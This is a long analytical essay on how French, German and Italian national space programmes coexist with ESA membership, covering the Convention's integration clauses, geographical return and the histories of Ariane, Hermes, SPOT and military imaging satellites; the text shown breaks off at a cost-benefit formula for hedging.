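# National space programmes kept alongside ESA membership, and what they imply for a shared AI project

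## What ESA membership asks of a state and what it leaves free

The European Space Agency (ESA) is an intergovernmental organisation through which 23 European states jointly fund and run space missions. It is separate from the European Union, although the Union pays it to develop satellites, and Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are members of ESA but not of the Union. France, Germany and Italy, its three largest funders, each also have a national space agency, budget and missions, some of them with partners outside Europe. Whether these national programmes strain ESA membership or are a normal part of it depends first on what the members agreed to in the agency's founding treaty, the ESA Convention.

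Ten states signed the ESA Convention on 30 May 1975, and Ireland followed in December. ESA replaced two 1960s bodies, ESRO for research satellites and ELDO for launch rockets. Venditti (2019), following the historians John Krige and Arturo Russo, writes that the obstacles to a common policy before the 1970s included the lack of a single institutional framework and the gap between the ambitions of national agencies and the joint effort. Governments took up the problem in July 1973 and struck a bargain that covered a European rocket, a crewed laboratory for the American space shuttle and, according to ESA's own history of the period, the coordination of national space programmes.

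### How members pay and what they get back

Every ESA member must pay for the mandatory activities: studies of future projects, technology research, shared services and the science programme, which builds space telescopes and planetary probes. ESA's Council bases each state's share on its average national income over three years, and no state's share can exceed 25%. Each member has one vote in the Council, which must agree unanimously on the total for each five-year period, so any member, however small, can block it. Mandatory activities account for only about 20% of what members pay in, according to ESA's guide for suppliers.

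The other 80% or so goes to optional programmes, which include Earth observation, telecommunications, rockets and human spaceflight. The Council first accepts a proposed programme by majority. A state that does not want to take part then has three months to formally declare itself "not interested", and the rest draw up a Declaration that fixes the phases, the expected cost and each participant's share. *The European Space Agency as a mechanism and an actor* (2018), a paper by ESA's legal department, classes these Declarations as international agreements among the participating states, which ESA then carries out. Under the treaty, the shares follow national income unless the participants agree otherwise, which in practice they do. ESA's *Funding* web page describes members as free to decide how far they get involved.

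A state that has joined an optional programme can still be outvoted in it. A new phase goes ahead if two thirds of the participants vote for it and together they pay at least two thirds of the contributions. A participant may withdraw because of cost overruns only if they exceed 20% of the agreed envelope.

States make most of these choices at ministerial councils, usually held every two to four years. A state's subscription is the sum it commits there, spread over several years. ESA (2025) announced that subscriptions at the Bremen council in November 2025 totalled €22.3bn.

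Much of that money goes home again. Under the rule of geographical return, ESA places contracts with each member's industry roughly in proportion to what the member pays. The measure is a return coefficient:

return coefficient = (state's share of the value of all contracts) ÷ (state's share of all contributions)

If a state pays 20% of the contributions and its firms win 18% of the contracts, its coefficient is 0.9. The ideal is 1, and the Council may never set the lower limit below 0.8, or 16% of the contracts in this example. ESA gives technologically interesting work a higher weight, so that a state cannot make up its share with work such as construction and catering. It also computes the coefficient separately for each programme and audits firms to check where they do the work.

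The geo-return rule has critics, and de Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* reported a plan to loosen it from 2026 by letting lead contractors choose their teams first and adjust the national shares later. ESA's Director General, Josef Aschbacher, has nonetheless called it "a very fundamental rule", as quoted in European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. The rule makes the choice between ESA and a national programme less stark for a government with a space industry to support, because its own firms do a good part of the work either way.

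### The three national agencies

CNES, the French space agency, dates from 1961. According to the French evaluation body Hcéres, it advises the government on space policy, carries that policy out and manages the resulting programmes. It also represents France at ESA. It answers to three ministers, including the minister for the armed forces. CNES (2025) reports a 2024 budget of €2,237.4m, including €864m for ESA, and 115 cooperation agreements. Its current projects include MMX, a Japanese-led mission to the moons of Mars in which France is a partner in its own right.

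In Germany and Italy, the people who negotiate the shared ESA programme also run a national one. The German Space Agency, which has about 350 staff in Bonn, is part of a large research centre, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and works for the government under a federal statute, the Space Tasks Transfer Act. *Countdown 43* (2026), an issue of the agency's magazine, lists among the agency's tasks the National Space Programme for Innovation and International Cooperation and the government's space security strategy. According to DLR, the agency also manages Germany's contributions to ESA. The Italian Space Agency (ASI), founded in 1988, likewise runs national missions and takes part in ESA for the government.

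Defence ministries handle most military space activity. ESA's purpose under the Convention is cooperation "for exclusively peaceful purposes", and the large military sums are spent outside the agency. For example, Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has announced €35bn for military space over five years, according to Advanced Television's *Germany outlines space commitment*. At Bremen, however, the members gave ESA a mandate for what ESA calls "non-aggressive defence purposes", and described this as a historic change.

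### What the Convention requires of national programmes

The preamble to the ESA Convention, in the consolidated text published by ESA (2010), sets the ambitious aim of integrating national programmes into a European one "as far and as fast as reasonably possible". Article II(c) lists integrating them "progressively and as completely as possible" among the agency's purposes, in particular for applications satellites, which serve practical uses such as communications. Article II defines the agency's purpose and places no duty on France or Italy, even though these phrases, read alone, would suit a body meant to replace national programmes. It also sets no date for integration and no measure of how complete it must be.

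ESA has modest tools for coordinating national programmes. Under Article V it must collect information, draw attention to "gaps and duplication" and give advice on harmonising programmes. The treaty does not define duplication, and members do not have to end any that ESA points out. Members have not changed this wording in half a century, and it is the same in the text that Slovenia ratified and printed in its official gazette, Uradni list (2024). The Council can also send members non-binding recommendations by a two-thirds majority. Article V lets it go further and adopt rules on coordination and integration, but only by a unanimous vote, so any state that wants to protect its national programme can veto them.

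Article VI comes closer to a restriction, since members may not set up new facilities "without having first examined the possibility of using the existing means". It requires only the examination, so a state that looks at an existing test chamber and finds it unsuitable may build another.

Other parts of the treaty presuppose national programmes. Article VIII provides for launchers that a member state has developed itself, and its preference for European rockets applies to ESA's missions, so a government can choose another rocket for a national satellite. Under Article IX, ESA must lend its facilities to any member that requests them for its own programmes and pays the cost, provided that ESA's work does not suffer. The Council may also vote to help with a project outside the shared programme. In June 2026, for example, it extended ESA's support for the Greek national satellite programme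 to 2031, with a further €361m, as ESA (2026) reported.

### Annex IV, step by step

The most specific duties are in Annex IV, on the "internationalisation of national programmes". Suppose Italy plans a civil radar satellite, alone or with another member.

Italy must notify the Director General before phase B begins. In this phase, called project definition, the team settles the design and cost after the first feasibility studies. Notice before then leaves others time to join. The duty and its deadline are clear enough that an arbitrator could tell whether Italy had met them.

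Italy then makes its offer to the other members. The offer's timing and content "should make it possible" for them to take on a significant share of the work. "Should" is weaker than the "shall" used for the notice. Italy may reply that sharing is impracticable, or attach conditions to who does what, as long as it gives ESA an early indication. Italy must also explain how it proposes to manage the project technically, and why.

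If Spain and Belgium answer, Italy has to use its "best endeavours" to accommodate all reasonable responses, which means it must try in earnest but need not succeed. The duty also depends on the parties agreeing on the cost and the division of work within the project's timetable. If they decide to run the satellite as an optional programme, Italy submits a formal proposal to ESA. The project can still go ahead inside ESA if it attracts fewer partners than Italy hoped. Italy can also build the satellite alone, since the annex does not oblige it to shrink or abandon the project.

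Annex IV opens by stating that each member "shall make available for participation by other Member States" any new civil project it intends to undertake. A lawyer who favoured integration could treat this as a duty in its own right. It seems better to read it as an aim, because the sentence calls it "the principal objective" of internationalisation and the steps above follow as the means to it. Even if it is a separate duty, Italy only has to open its project to others, not abandon it.

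The rules are looser still if Italy's partner is a state outside ESA, such as Japan or the United States. Italy must then use its best endeavours to see that the project does not prejudice ESA's scientific, economic or industrial objectives. It has to inform the agency only so far as it judges that doing so would not harm the project. Once it has reported a project, it must discuss wider participation with the other members, but a government can easily avoid that discussion by judging that reporting the project would harm it.

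Defence projects are exempt from the main procedure because the duties to notify and to offer a share cover only "civil" projects. Under a general exception in Article III, a state may also withhold information it obtained outside ESA if sharing it would conflict with its own security or its agreements with third parties.

The binding duties carry sanctions. The United Nations' *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1983) allows any party to a dispute to take it to arbitration if the Council fails to settle it, and the award is final. Two thirds of the members can also vote to end the membership of a state that fails to fulfil its obligations. The Council seems very unlikely to use that power over a late notice, especially against a country that supplies a large part of the budget.

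### How far states have used it

Little is known about how often states have gone through these steps. ESA does not appear to publish a count of the notices it receives or of the national projects that other members joined as a result. The annex took effect only in October 1980, when France ratified the Convention and brought it into force. Until then, according to the agency's archivists (ESA, 2025), ESA worked under the old ESRO treaty and followed the new one as far as it could. Governments that began national projects in the 1970s therefore had no binding duty to offer them to anyone.

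The limited indirect evidence suggests that integration has mattered less than the drafters hoped. In 1977 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, PACE, was already calling for the members' space expertise to become fully part of ESA's programmes, above all in telecommunications. When ESA's lawyers summarised Article II(c) in 2018, they mentioned coordinating the European and national programmes but not integrating them, though they did go on to call the agency an "integrator". In the same paper ESA put its share of public space spending in Europe at about 60%. Some of the remaining 40% will have been military or European Union money, so the figure does not measure national civil programmes, but it is a long way from complete integration. None of this proves that Annex IV goes unused, since officials could exchange notices without leaving a public trace.

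### Hedge, supplement, substitute, duplicate

A national project can relate to the shared programme in several ways. For example, a state might belong to ESA and also fly its own radar satellite.

The satellite is a *supplement* if it adds something the shared programme does not provide and the state keeps contributing to ESA as it otherwise would. For example, ESA might fly cameras while the state flies radar.

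It is a *duplicate* if ESA already has, or is building, a system that does the same job for the same users.

A national programme is a *substitute* if it takes the place of shared work, for example if the state pays ESA less, or stays out of an ESA radar programme, because it has its own satellite. Conversely, money paid to ESA can replace money the state would have spent at home, which is known as crowding out.

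A national programme is a *hedge* if the state pays to keep it so that the state can still act if the shared body fails or outvotes it.

One satellite can fit more than one of these descriptions. A second radar system may be a duplicate that looks wasteful in an ordinary year, but also a hedge in case the shared system does not meet the state's needs. Each description also requires different evidence. Technical specifications and a list of users are enough to identify a duplicate. Calling a project a substitute is a claim about what the state would have paid into ESA without it, which no budget table shows directly. A hedge depends on motive, so the evidence has to come from the reasons ministers gave when they approved the money, or from a case in which the state used its own system because the shared one did not meet its needs.

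## The view that shared programmes absorb national ones

The Convention aims to integrate national programmes into a European one, which suggests that national space ambition should fade as ESA grows. On this view, states may still start projects of their own, but the large ones end up in the shared programme. National agencies are left with small satellites, studies and representing their governments at ESA.

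The main argument for this view is cost. The preamble to the Convention, in the United Nations text, says that the resources needed for space are "beyond the means of any single European country". Ferrazzani (2016), in *The European Space Agency as a European Institution*, writes that several members depend on ESA as the main technical organisation for meeting their national space objectives. Larger states have a further reason to pool their resources, because a government that brings its partners a good design can lead a project it could not comfortably pay for alone, and their satellites provide it with business. Even a state as attached to its independence as France might then willingly hand over its best projects.

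Europeanisation means moving a project that began as a national one into the shared programme. The best-known examples are three French projects (the Ariane rocket, the Meteosat weather satellite and the Hermes spaceplane) and Italy's Vega rocket.

### The French rocket that became Ariane

France put a satellite into orbit with its own small rocket, Diamant, in 1965, becoming the third country to do so after the Soviet Union and the United States. Diamant succeeded in 10 of its 12 launches, according to CNES (2014), but it was too small for communications satellites. These need to reach geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. To launch them, Europe was relying on ELDO, the joint launcher organisation, and its rocket Europa, which had a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third stage.

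On 5 November 1971 Europa II, the newest version of ELDO's rocket, broke up about two and a half minutes after lift-off. *A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000) describes the inquiry that followed as a damning indictment of how ELDO and its contractors had managed the project. Member states had pooled their money, but national agencies placed the contracts with their own firms, and ELDO's secretariat had little technical authority over them. Two German companies each wired half of the third stage, and nobody was responsible for making the halves work together.

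CNES formed a working group on a replacement in March 1972, according to SpaceDaily's *Thirty five years of Ariane* (2014). In September it published a plan for a national rocket, which became known as L3S, from the French for "third-generation substitute launcher". The cautious design took its first stage from Europa III, ELDO's planned next rocket, based the second stage on the first, and added a third stage whose engine was already well into development.

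France wanted its own launcher largely because of the conditions the United States set for launching European satellites. NASA would launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, without conditions only if it was purely experimental. Commercial use would need clearance under the American reading of the rules of Intelsat, the international satellite operator. Krige and Russo write that this strengthened those in Paris who thought Europe needed its own launcher.

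In December 1972 the French industry minister, Jean Charbonnel, asked the other European governments to help pay for the French national plan. They would pay 40% of the cost, and France would pay the rest and bear the development risks. CNES would have executive responsibility, a French firm or French-led consortium would be the prime contractor, and the rocket would have priority over foreign ones for European launches.

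France did not build L3S alone because a shared programme would cost it less. CNES estimated the national version at 1,824 million francs in 1973 prices, plus a 20% contingency, for a total of about 2,190 million. The European version was more expensive, at 2,472 million including contingency, but France's eventual 62.5% share came to only about 1,545 million. France also had to contribute roughly 220 million to its partners' projects. Altogether, it could expect to pay about a fifth less than it would have alone, for a rocket that CNES would still run. These estimates were made before development began and may not cover exactly the same items, but it is clear enough that sharing would save France money.

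### The package deal of 1973

France's partners had other priorities. Germany had lost its enthusiasm for a European launcher and wanted to build Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly inside the American space shuttle. Britain did not want to pay for a launcher and proposed Marots, an experimental satellite for communicating with ships.

Ministers failed to agree in Brussels on 12 July 1973 and met again on 31 July, two weeks before NASA's deadline for a commitment to Spacelab. The chairman, the Belgian minister Charles Hanin, suspended the meeting and asked each delegation in private for the most it could pay, but the pledges fell short. Italy's government could not yet commit, so the ministers assigned the shortfall to a budget line called "Italy and others" and signed at five in the morning. According to ESA's *The origins of Ariane* (2009), each of the three large states knew that it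 would get its own project only by supporting the others'. In a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard, the British minister, Michael Heseltine, listed the results as the three projects and the single agency that became ESA.

The main shares pledged that night, as given by Krige and Russo, were:

| Project | France | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3S rocket | 62.5% | about 18.5% | about 2.5% |
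| Spacelab | 10% | 52.55% | 6.3% |
| Marots | 15% | 20% | 56% |

Venditti (2019), in *Europeanization of Space*, gives 59.5% for France and 19.6% for Germany as their shares in the new agency. These are more likely the final shares in the L3S rocket, because they are so close to the pledges for it.

Of the three projects, only L3S was a national plan that its owner handed over. Spacelab grew out of an American offer, and Germany had no national laboratory to give up for it. Britain's case comes closest to fitting the absorption view. Britain was studying a national maritime satellite, GTS, while ESRO was studying Marots for much the same purpose. Heseltine disliked the overlap and first wanted to make GTS a European project, but then put the money into Marots instead. He had already proposed in November 1972 phasing out national programmes gradually, and had offered to move all of Britain's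 space spending into the single agency.

The French were much less keen on integration. Venditti quotes Perry Goodman, a British official in Paris, who wrote in his notes of a lunch in March 1973 that the French were unenthusiastic about a European space agency but "would go along with it" if Britain paid towards L3S. One diplomat's lunch notes are weak evidence of a government's motives, but they are consistent with the terms Charbonnel had set.

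France got most of what it wanted. Under geographical return, about 60% of the work went to French industry. The rocket, renamed Ariane, first flew on 24 December 1979 from Kourou in French Guiana. ESA delegated management of the programme to CNES until a reform that ministers agreed in 2003.

Germany took the industrial lead on Spacelab, but Europe could not use the laboratory as it liked. A consortium led by VFW-Fokker/ERNO won the main contract, worth 180 million ECU (the European currency unit that preceded the euro), in June 1974. According to ESA, Europe agreed to give NASA the first flight unit free of charge in return for a shared first mission. NASA later bought one more set.

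CNES eventually lost control of Ariane when it agreed in 2003, after failures of the Ariane 5 rocket, to return authority to ESA. In Via Satellite's *ESA Regains Control Over Ariane 5 Program* (2003), ESA official Franco Bonacina explained that the work had been spread over too many contractors and responsibility delegated to too many people. ESA now manages new Ariane programmes directly, though it still draws on CNES's expertise. Supporters of the absorption view can fairly count this as a late success, though it took thirty years and resulted from a run of technical failures rather than from the treaty's integration clause.

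### Meteosat, the most complete transfer

In the early 1970s France was designing a geostationary weather satellite, Meteosat, in discussion with NASA. ESRO was then turning from pure science towards practical applications, and in December 1971 nine states agreed to fund a weather satellite, up to a ceiling of 115 million accounting units (the currency of ESRO's budget, worth about 5.6 francs each in 1973). There was some disagreement over which satellite to build. Krige and Russo write that France prevailed, and that the programme would make Meteosat a European project, with a team at the CNES centre in Toulouse drawn half from ESRO and half from the French project.

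France got better financial terms than it had for L3S. States contributed according to national income, so the others paid most of the cost of a satellite that originated in France. A French company, Aerospatiale, also led the industrial work, according to ESA (2018). Prototypes followed in 1977, 1981 and 1988.

Over time, Meteosat stopped being French in any important sense. In 1983, European states signed a convention to create Eumetsat, which runs weather satellites for its members. ESA bought and operated the next three Meteosats, launched between 1989 and 1993, on Eumetsat's behalf. France has not built a competing national series. Weather forecasting suits this kind of transfer unusually well, because one satellite over the equator can photograph all of Europe and every weather service needs much the same pictures. A state gains little from having its own weather satellite, so it is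 risky to generalise from Meteosat to rockets or military satellites.

### Vega

Italy followed the French example on a smaller scale. ASI and Italian industry worked on a small national launcher, Vega, in the 1990s, and ESA then adopted it as an optional programme. Italy paid well over half of the development cost. The prime contractor was an Italian company controlled by the rocket maker Avio, and ESA ran the programme from its centre at Frascati, near Rome. Vega first flew in February 2012.

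As with Ariane, the state that started the programme kept the industrial lead and shared the cost. But the two rockets have since become harder to separate. Ferrazzani describes how ministers approved a larger Vega C and a new Ariane 6 that would share a solid-fuel booster, the P120C, to save money. Italy could still leave the programme, but a national Vega C would then depend on a part that was designed for the shared programme and partly paid for by it. The same is true of France and Ariane 6. The common booster probably binds the two states more tightly than the Convention's promise of integration does.

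### Did the ambition disappear or move?

The absorption view is right at least about launchers, where the shared programme replaced France's national one. The French rocket Diamant last flew in 1975. Since then, France has relied on Ariane for its large satellites and has never built a separate national rocket of the same class.

It is much less clear that France's ambition shrank. France used the shared programme to build a bigger rocket than it wanted to pay for alone. CNES managed Ariane for three decades, French firms did most of the work, and every launch took place on French territory. Forty years after the first flight, the CNES president, Jean-Yves Le Gall, still credited Ariane with putting "la France et l'Europe", in that order, in the front rank of space powers. The division of money and work is better evidence, because Le Gall was writing the preface to a commemorative booklet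 by an association of former CNES staff (Association Amicale des Anciens du CNES, 2021), where some national pride is to be expected.

In the 1971 negotiations, France was turning its weather satellite into a European project, but it did not want ESRO to take over its national research. The chairman of ESRO's council, Giampiero Puppi, proposed spending about 15 million accounting units a year on basic activities and common costs, more than half of it on technology research. Krige and Russo report that France forced the total down to 10 million, with only about 4 million for technology, because it thought states could develop space technology in their national programmes. Sweden protested that a small country without a large national programme had no other way to acquire the skills it needed to take part.

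A Belgian minister, Théo Lefèvre, had described a similar division of labour in 1968. He told his colleagues that Belgium and several other states looked to European cooperation for long-term programmes that could transform their industries, and kept smaller projects with quick economic returns national. This is a more plausible version of the absorption view than the one in the Convention. It predicts that pooling will take only the projects that are too large for one state. But it does not explain why some large projects, such as the French SPOT Earth observation satellites, stayed national. A history that covers only the projects that moved will overstate ESA's pull.

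The view also fits small members better than large ones. Sweden could not lead a rocket programme and had little to transfer, so pooling gave it abilities it would otherwise have lacked. France, Germany and Italy could each threaten to act alone, and sometimes did. Venditti recounts that in November 1970 the French, German and Belgian delegates warned the others that their three countries would build a launcher anyway. Such a threat is credible only if the state keeps engineers and firms that could carry it out, so a large state has reason to keep a national programme even when it plans to pool its biggest projects.

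### Hermes and the risk of handing a project over

Hermes was a small crewed spaceplane that would have flown on top of Ariane 5. The idea came from Frédéric d'Allest at CNES, who had been Ariane's first project manager. CNES brought in the aircraft makers Aérospatiale and Dassault, but France soon found it could not sustain the project alone. According to EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, CNES then deliberately repeated its Ariane strategy of 1973. ESA recognised the project in 1985 and formally made it a European one in 1987.

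The French share was again large. The blog Spaceflight Histories, a weak source, puts it at 50% of the work. Hermes was to carry a crew of three, service the Columbus Free Flyer, a small orbiting laboratory, and visit the planned American space station.

This time the strategy failed. German and British officials doubted from the start that Europe could afford Hermes. The plane grew too heavy for its rocket, and the loss of the American shuttle Challenger in 1986 had raised the safety standard it had to meet. Costs rose, and reunification then gave Germany more urgent uses for its money. Many Germans also objected to what they saw as a French bid for leadership. On 10 November 1992 the ESA Council put the project into a three-year "reorientation", from which it never emerged. ESA's *Hermes Wings For Europe* notes that the agency also gave up its plans for a version of Ariane 5 safe enough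 to carry people. It also dropped the Free Flyer because of its cost.

Giving Hermes to ESA is probably not why France lost its spaceplane. France had turned to its partners because it could not afford the project alone, and a national Hermes would have had the same weight and safety problems. Opposition was also strong in France, where the Academy of Sciences published several reports against spending on an independent European crewed programme at the expense of research. A French government acting alone might well have cancelled Hermes sooner.

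France did give up the power to decide alone. Under ESA's double two-thirds rule, a state that pays half of an optional programme can block its next phase but cannot start it without other states' support. Once Germany's priorities changed, French determination was no longer enough to secure the next phase.

The terms of the Ariane deal had protected France better. D'Allest recalled, in an interview that Venditti cites, that the states had made "irreversible undertakings" in 1973 to fund all seven years of development. With Hermes, they kept the right to decide again after the first phase, and they used it. The Ariane partners had also received something they wanted in return, and the rocket used stages and engines that engineers largely understood. Hermes required new technology and had no agreed purpose once the Cold War ended.

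A state that hands a project over to a shared programme may also struggle to take it back. After 1992 no French government revived Hermes as a national programme, and ESA turned to the United States and Russia for human spaceflight. France kept its astronauts, but they have always flown in other countries' spacecraft.

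## The view that national programmes supplement ESA

French and German officials tend to present their national missions as adding to ESA's work, and Italy's record fits this view. On this view, a national programme trains the engineers and firms that later win ESA contracts. It can serve the armed forces, which ESA for a long time could not, and it lets the government choose its partners for each mission. It also gives the state a fallback if ESA refuses a project or a shared programme fails.

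The French government's *National space strategy* for 2025 to 2040 aims to make France a leading space power together with Europe. The same passage warns that "without military capability, without launchers and industry, there can be no space power". CNES argues that technology that serves both soldiers and civilians costs its users less and keeps French industry competitive. Germany's space commander, Major General Michael Traut, wants strong national capabilities first and connections between them second. He told a conference in Brussels that "only if you have something to offer can you expect something in return" (Soler, 2026, *War has reached space, and Europe isn’t ready*).

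These speakers all run national programmes or depend on them, so their statements alone are not enough to show that the programmes supplement ESA. A better test is to ask, for each main mission, why the state did not do the work in ESA.

### SPOT, the satellite that ESA turned down

SPOT was a series of French civil satellites that photographed farmland, coasts and mineral resources. CNES engineers in Toulouse studied a first design in 1974. According to Ifri's *The Vegetation Programme* (2013), France proposed SPOT as a European project in February 1977, but only Belgium and Sweden supported it.

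In a memorandum to parliament, printed in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp houdende goedkeuring van de Overeenkomst* (1980), the Belgian government explained that most of the other members wanted a more ambitious Earth observation programme with different aims, priorities and deadlines. France then made SPOT a national project and invited the other European states, one by one, to take part. This is close to the procedure in Annex IV of the ESA Convention, although the annex was not yet binding. SPOT was approved in February 1978, according to Gil Denis, an engineer writing on the CNES website.

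Belgium joined France's SPOT satellite programme on terms signed in June 1979. It paid a fixed 310 million Belgian francs at 1978 prices, including 45 million towards the launch, plus up to 15% for unexpected technical problems. In return, CNES guaranteed it 4% of the satellite's working time each year, in line with its share of the industrial cost of developing the spacecraft, and supplied the images for little more than the cost of copying them. Belgium owned no part of SPOT, so France alone was liable for any damage the launch caused. Belgium mainly wanted work for its high-technology firms, and CNES promised to use their equipment again on later satellites if the price was fair.

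The Belgian government asked for that promise because it thought ESA would probably reuse SPOT's platform, the part of the satellite that supplies power and control to the instruments. ESA did reuse it for ERS-1, its first radar satellite, which flew in 1991. SPOT-1 had reached orbit on 22 February 1986, more than two years late. SPOT's cameras and ERS-1's radar did different jobs, so SPOT was a supplement in the sense defined earlier, and it saved ESA some development work.

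France launched four more SPOT satellites by 2002. Although these were national satellites, SPOT-4 carried a vegetation-monitoring instrument that France had developed with Belgium, Italy, Sweden and the European Union, according to Ifri.

### French military satellites

France wanted its own satellite images for military reasons. *History of the French reconnaissance system* (2016) lists the aims of French planners in the 1970s: to depend less on American intelligence, to help choose nuclear targets, and to observe the Soviet missile defences around Moscow. No government would entrust nuclear targeting to an agency with a dozen members and a treaty that limited it to peaceful purposes. France therefore had no reason to propose a reconnaissance satellite to ESA, so ESA never refused one.

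France cancelled a first design, SAMRO, in 1982, according to the forum thread *Early European earth observation satellites projects*, a weak source that draws on a 2016 history by French specialists. The work on SAMRO fed into Helios, whose first satellite flew in July 1995 with Italy and Spain as partners. Brachet (2000), then head of CNES, wrote that the agency's experience with SPOT had made it the defence ministry's ideal partner for Helios. He had an interest in the claim, but it is supported by the fact that France had flown three SPOT satellites before its first military one.

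The current system, CSO, has three satellites of about 3.5 tonnes each, at altitudes between 480 and 800 km. The lower orbit gives finer detail and the higher one wider coverage. CNES's *CSO / MUSIS* lists the French defence procurement agency as the owner and December 2018, December 2020 and March 2025 as the launch dates.

Germany and Italy also keep most of their military space work outside ESA. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Buying Time, Building Sovereignty* (2026) treats this as an established division of labour in Europe.

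### French missions with NASA and China

SWOT, a French-American satellite launched in December 2022, measures the height of oceans, lakes and rivers. NASA supplied the main radar and the launch, and CNES supplied the body of the satellite and other instruments. The two agencies had measured sea level together since 1992, when they launched TOPEX/Poseidon. ESA's own sea-level satellites take readings along a narrow line beneath their path, while SWOT covers a wide band on either side. NASA had the expertise for the new radar, so a direct deal probably gave France access to it sooner and more cheaply than an ESA programme could have.

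The SVOM satellite, launched from China in June 2024, looks for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from collapsing or colliding stars. A French instrument with a wide view detects the burst, and the satellite turns within minutes so that its narrower telescopes can study the fading light. France and China each supplied two of the four instruments.

France could not count on ESA for a mission like SVOM. ESA chooses its science missions by competition, and in 2021 it chose a Venus orbiter over THESEUS, a proposed European gamma-ray burst telescope. That decision did not lead to SVOM, which was already well into development, but it shows the risk of relying on ESA alone. The argument about free choice of partners is weaker here than it seems, because ESA also works with China. It took part in Einstein Probe, a Chinese X-ray satellite launched in January 2024. Working directly with China gave France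 half of the instruments and only one partner to negotiate with.

### German missions

GRACE, a German-American mission launched in March 2002, measured the Earth's gravity with two satellites flying about 220 km apart. When the leading satellite approached an area of stronger gravity, such as a mountain range, it sped up slightly and the gap widened. By tracking the gap to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, scientists could map gravity every month and work out where ice sheets and groundwater were shrinking. NASA paid for the satellites, which were built in Germany, and Germany provided the launch and ran them in orbit.

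NASA chose GRACE in a competition in 1997, and ESA chose its own gravity mission, GOCE, two years later. GOCE mapped the permanent gravity field in fine detail, while GRACE tracked monthly changes, which GOCE could not do. Germany and NASA launched a successor to GRACE in 2018, long after GOCE had successfully finished its work.

TerraSAR-X, launched in June 2007, is a civil radar satellite that DLR and the company Astrium jointly paid for. Researchers got the data through DLR, and Astrium could sell images to other customers. ESA's radar satellites used a longer wavelength and covered wider areas in less detail. Germany had also flown radars of the same type as TerraSAR-X on the American space shuttle, and a national mission continued that line of technology under German leadership.

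In 2010 DLR added a near-identical satellite, TanDEM-X. The two satellites flew a few hundred metres apart and observed the same ground from slightly different positions. DLR used the paired observations to calculate the height of the ground and map all the Earth's land. Germany could add this mission cheaply because it already owned the first satellite and controlled its orbit.

SAR-Lupe, the military counterpart, is a set of five small radar satellites launched between 2006 and 2008 for the German armed forces. Accounts of the programme usually trace it to the Kosovo war of 1999, when German commanders had to rely on images from their allies. As with Helios, ESA had nothing comparable to offer. Germany's planned military communications network, SATCOMBw 4, is harder to describe as a supplement because a shared system for the same purpose is also under way.

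### Italian missions

Italy's COSMO-SkyMed serves both civil and military users. ASI and the defence ministry paid for its four radar satellites, launched between 2007 and 2010, which observe floods and earthquakes as well as targets of military interest. Military requests can take priority over civil ones, which would be awkward for ESA because it answers to more than 20 governments. The mixed use also makes it unclear how far Annex IV's duty to offer "civil" projects to other members applied.

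Italy's first COSMO-SkyMed satellite and Germany's TerraSAR-X launched a week apart in June 2007, and both used the same radar band. Each supplemented ESA's fleet, but they overlapped with each other. So even if each country's missions supplement ESA's, Europe can still pay twice for similar equipment.

The cargo modules are an unusual case because Italy dealt directly with NASA on the International Space Station, a project in which ESA was also a partner. ASI and NASA signed an agreement in December 1991 and revised it in 1997. Italy built three pressurised modules, Leonardo, Raffaello and Donatello, to carry supplies to the station in the shuttle's cargo bay. NASA owned all three but flew only Leonardo and Raffaello. In exchange, Italy received research time on the station and flights for its astronauts, on top of what it got through ESA.

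If Italy had offered the modules through ESA, it would have shared those benefits with the other members. It would also have had to wait, because ESA's members did not settle their contribution to the station until 1995. Leonardo first flew in March 2001, while ESA's laboratory, Columbus, reached the station in 2008.

### Do national skills win ESA contracts?

Some of the hardware supports the view that national programmes supplement ESA. ESA's Columbus laboratory has the same basic structure as Italy's cargo modules, and the same Turin factory worked on both. The Italian company that had built COSMO-SkyMed was the main contractor for Sentinel-1, the radar satellites that ESA developed for the European Union. The German plant that had built TerraSAR-X supplied the radar.

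Italy and Germany pay a large part of ESA's budget, so under geographical return their firms would have received contracts of similar value even without national programmes. National experience is more likely to affect which contracts they get. A firm that has already built a radar satellite can lead the next one, while a firm without that experience may only get to supply parts. Sweden complained about this in 1971.

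### How the three countries exchange military images

Photographic satellites such as Helios and CSO need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out their own radio pulses, so they work at night and through cloud, but their images are harder to interpret. France built photographic satellites while Germany and Italy built radar satellites, so they had a reason to trade images.

CNES (2024) lists the terms on which France exchanges satellite images with Germany and Italy. Germany gives France access to images from SAR-Lupe and its successor, SARah, under agreements made at Schwerin in 2002. Italy gives France access to COSMO-SkyMed images under what CNES calls the Turin agreement, which it dates to 2004. France supplies Helios and CSO images in return. Germany also helped to pay for the third CSO satellite, and Sweden contributes a ground station at Kiruna, which satellites in polar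 orbits pass often because it is in the far north.

CSO started as a French programme in 2010. According to Shephard Media's *Airbus launches final CSO observation satellite for French Armed Forces*, Germany and Sweden joined in 2015, followed by Belgium, Italy, Spain, Switzerland, Poland and Greece between 2017 and 2024. Unlike the participants in an ESA optional programme, most of these partners joined after France had settled the main design.

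Six European countries also planned something closer to a common system, called MUSIS, which would have given them access to all their military imaging satellites through one shared ground network. Defense Industry Daily's *MUSIS* reports that governments short of money did not want to pay for the network and disagreed about the value of photographic satellites. In the reduced version that survives, CSO's ground equipment gives users access to the German radar satellites, and a common software layer connects it to the Italian ones.

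The exchanges are good evidence for Traut's argument, since Germany and Italy got French images largely because they had radar images to offer. The exchanges also spared France the cost of its own radar satellites. But they leave France dependent on two other governments for images at night or through cloud, and they do not create a European system. IRIS (2026), a French research institute, still describes Europe's national, shared and commercial imaging satellites as loosely coordinated.

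### When is a national programme a hedge?

Officials often describe national programmes as insurance. Insurance is worth buying only if the risk is large enough for the price, and the same applies to a fallback satellite. Let *p* be the chance that the shared programme fails or shuts the state out, *L* the loss that the fallback would then avoid, and *c* the cost of the fallback. The fallback is worth keeping if:

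*p* × *L* > *c*

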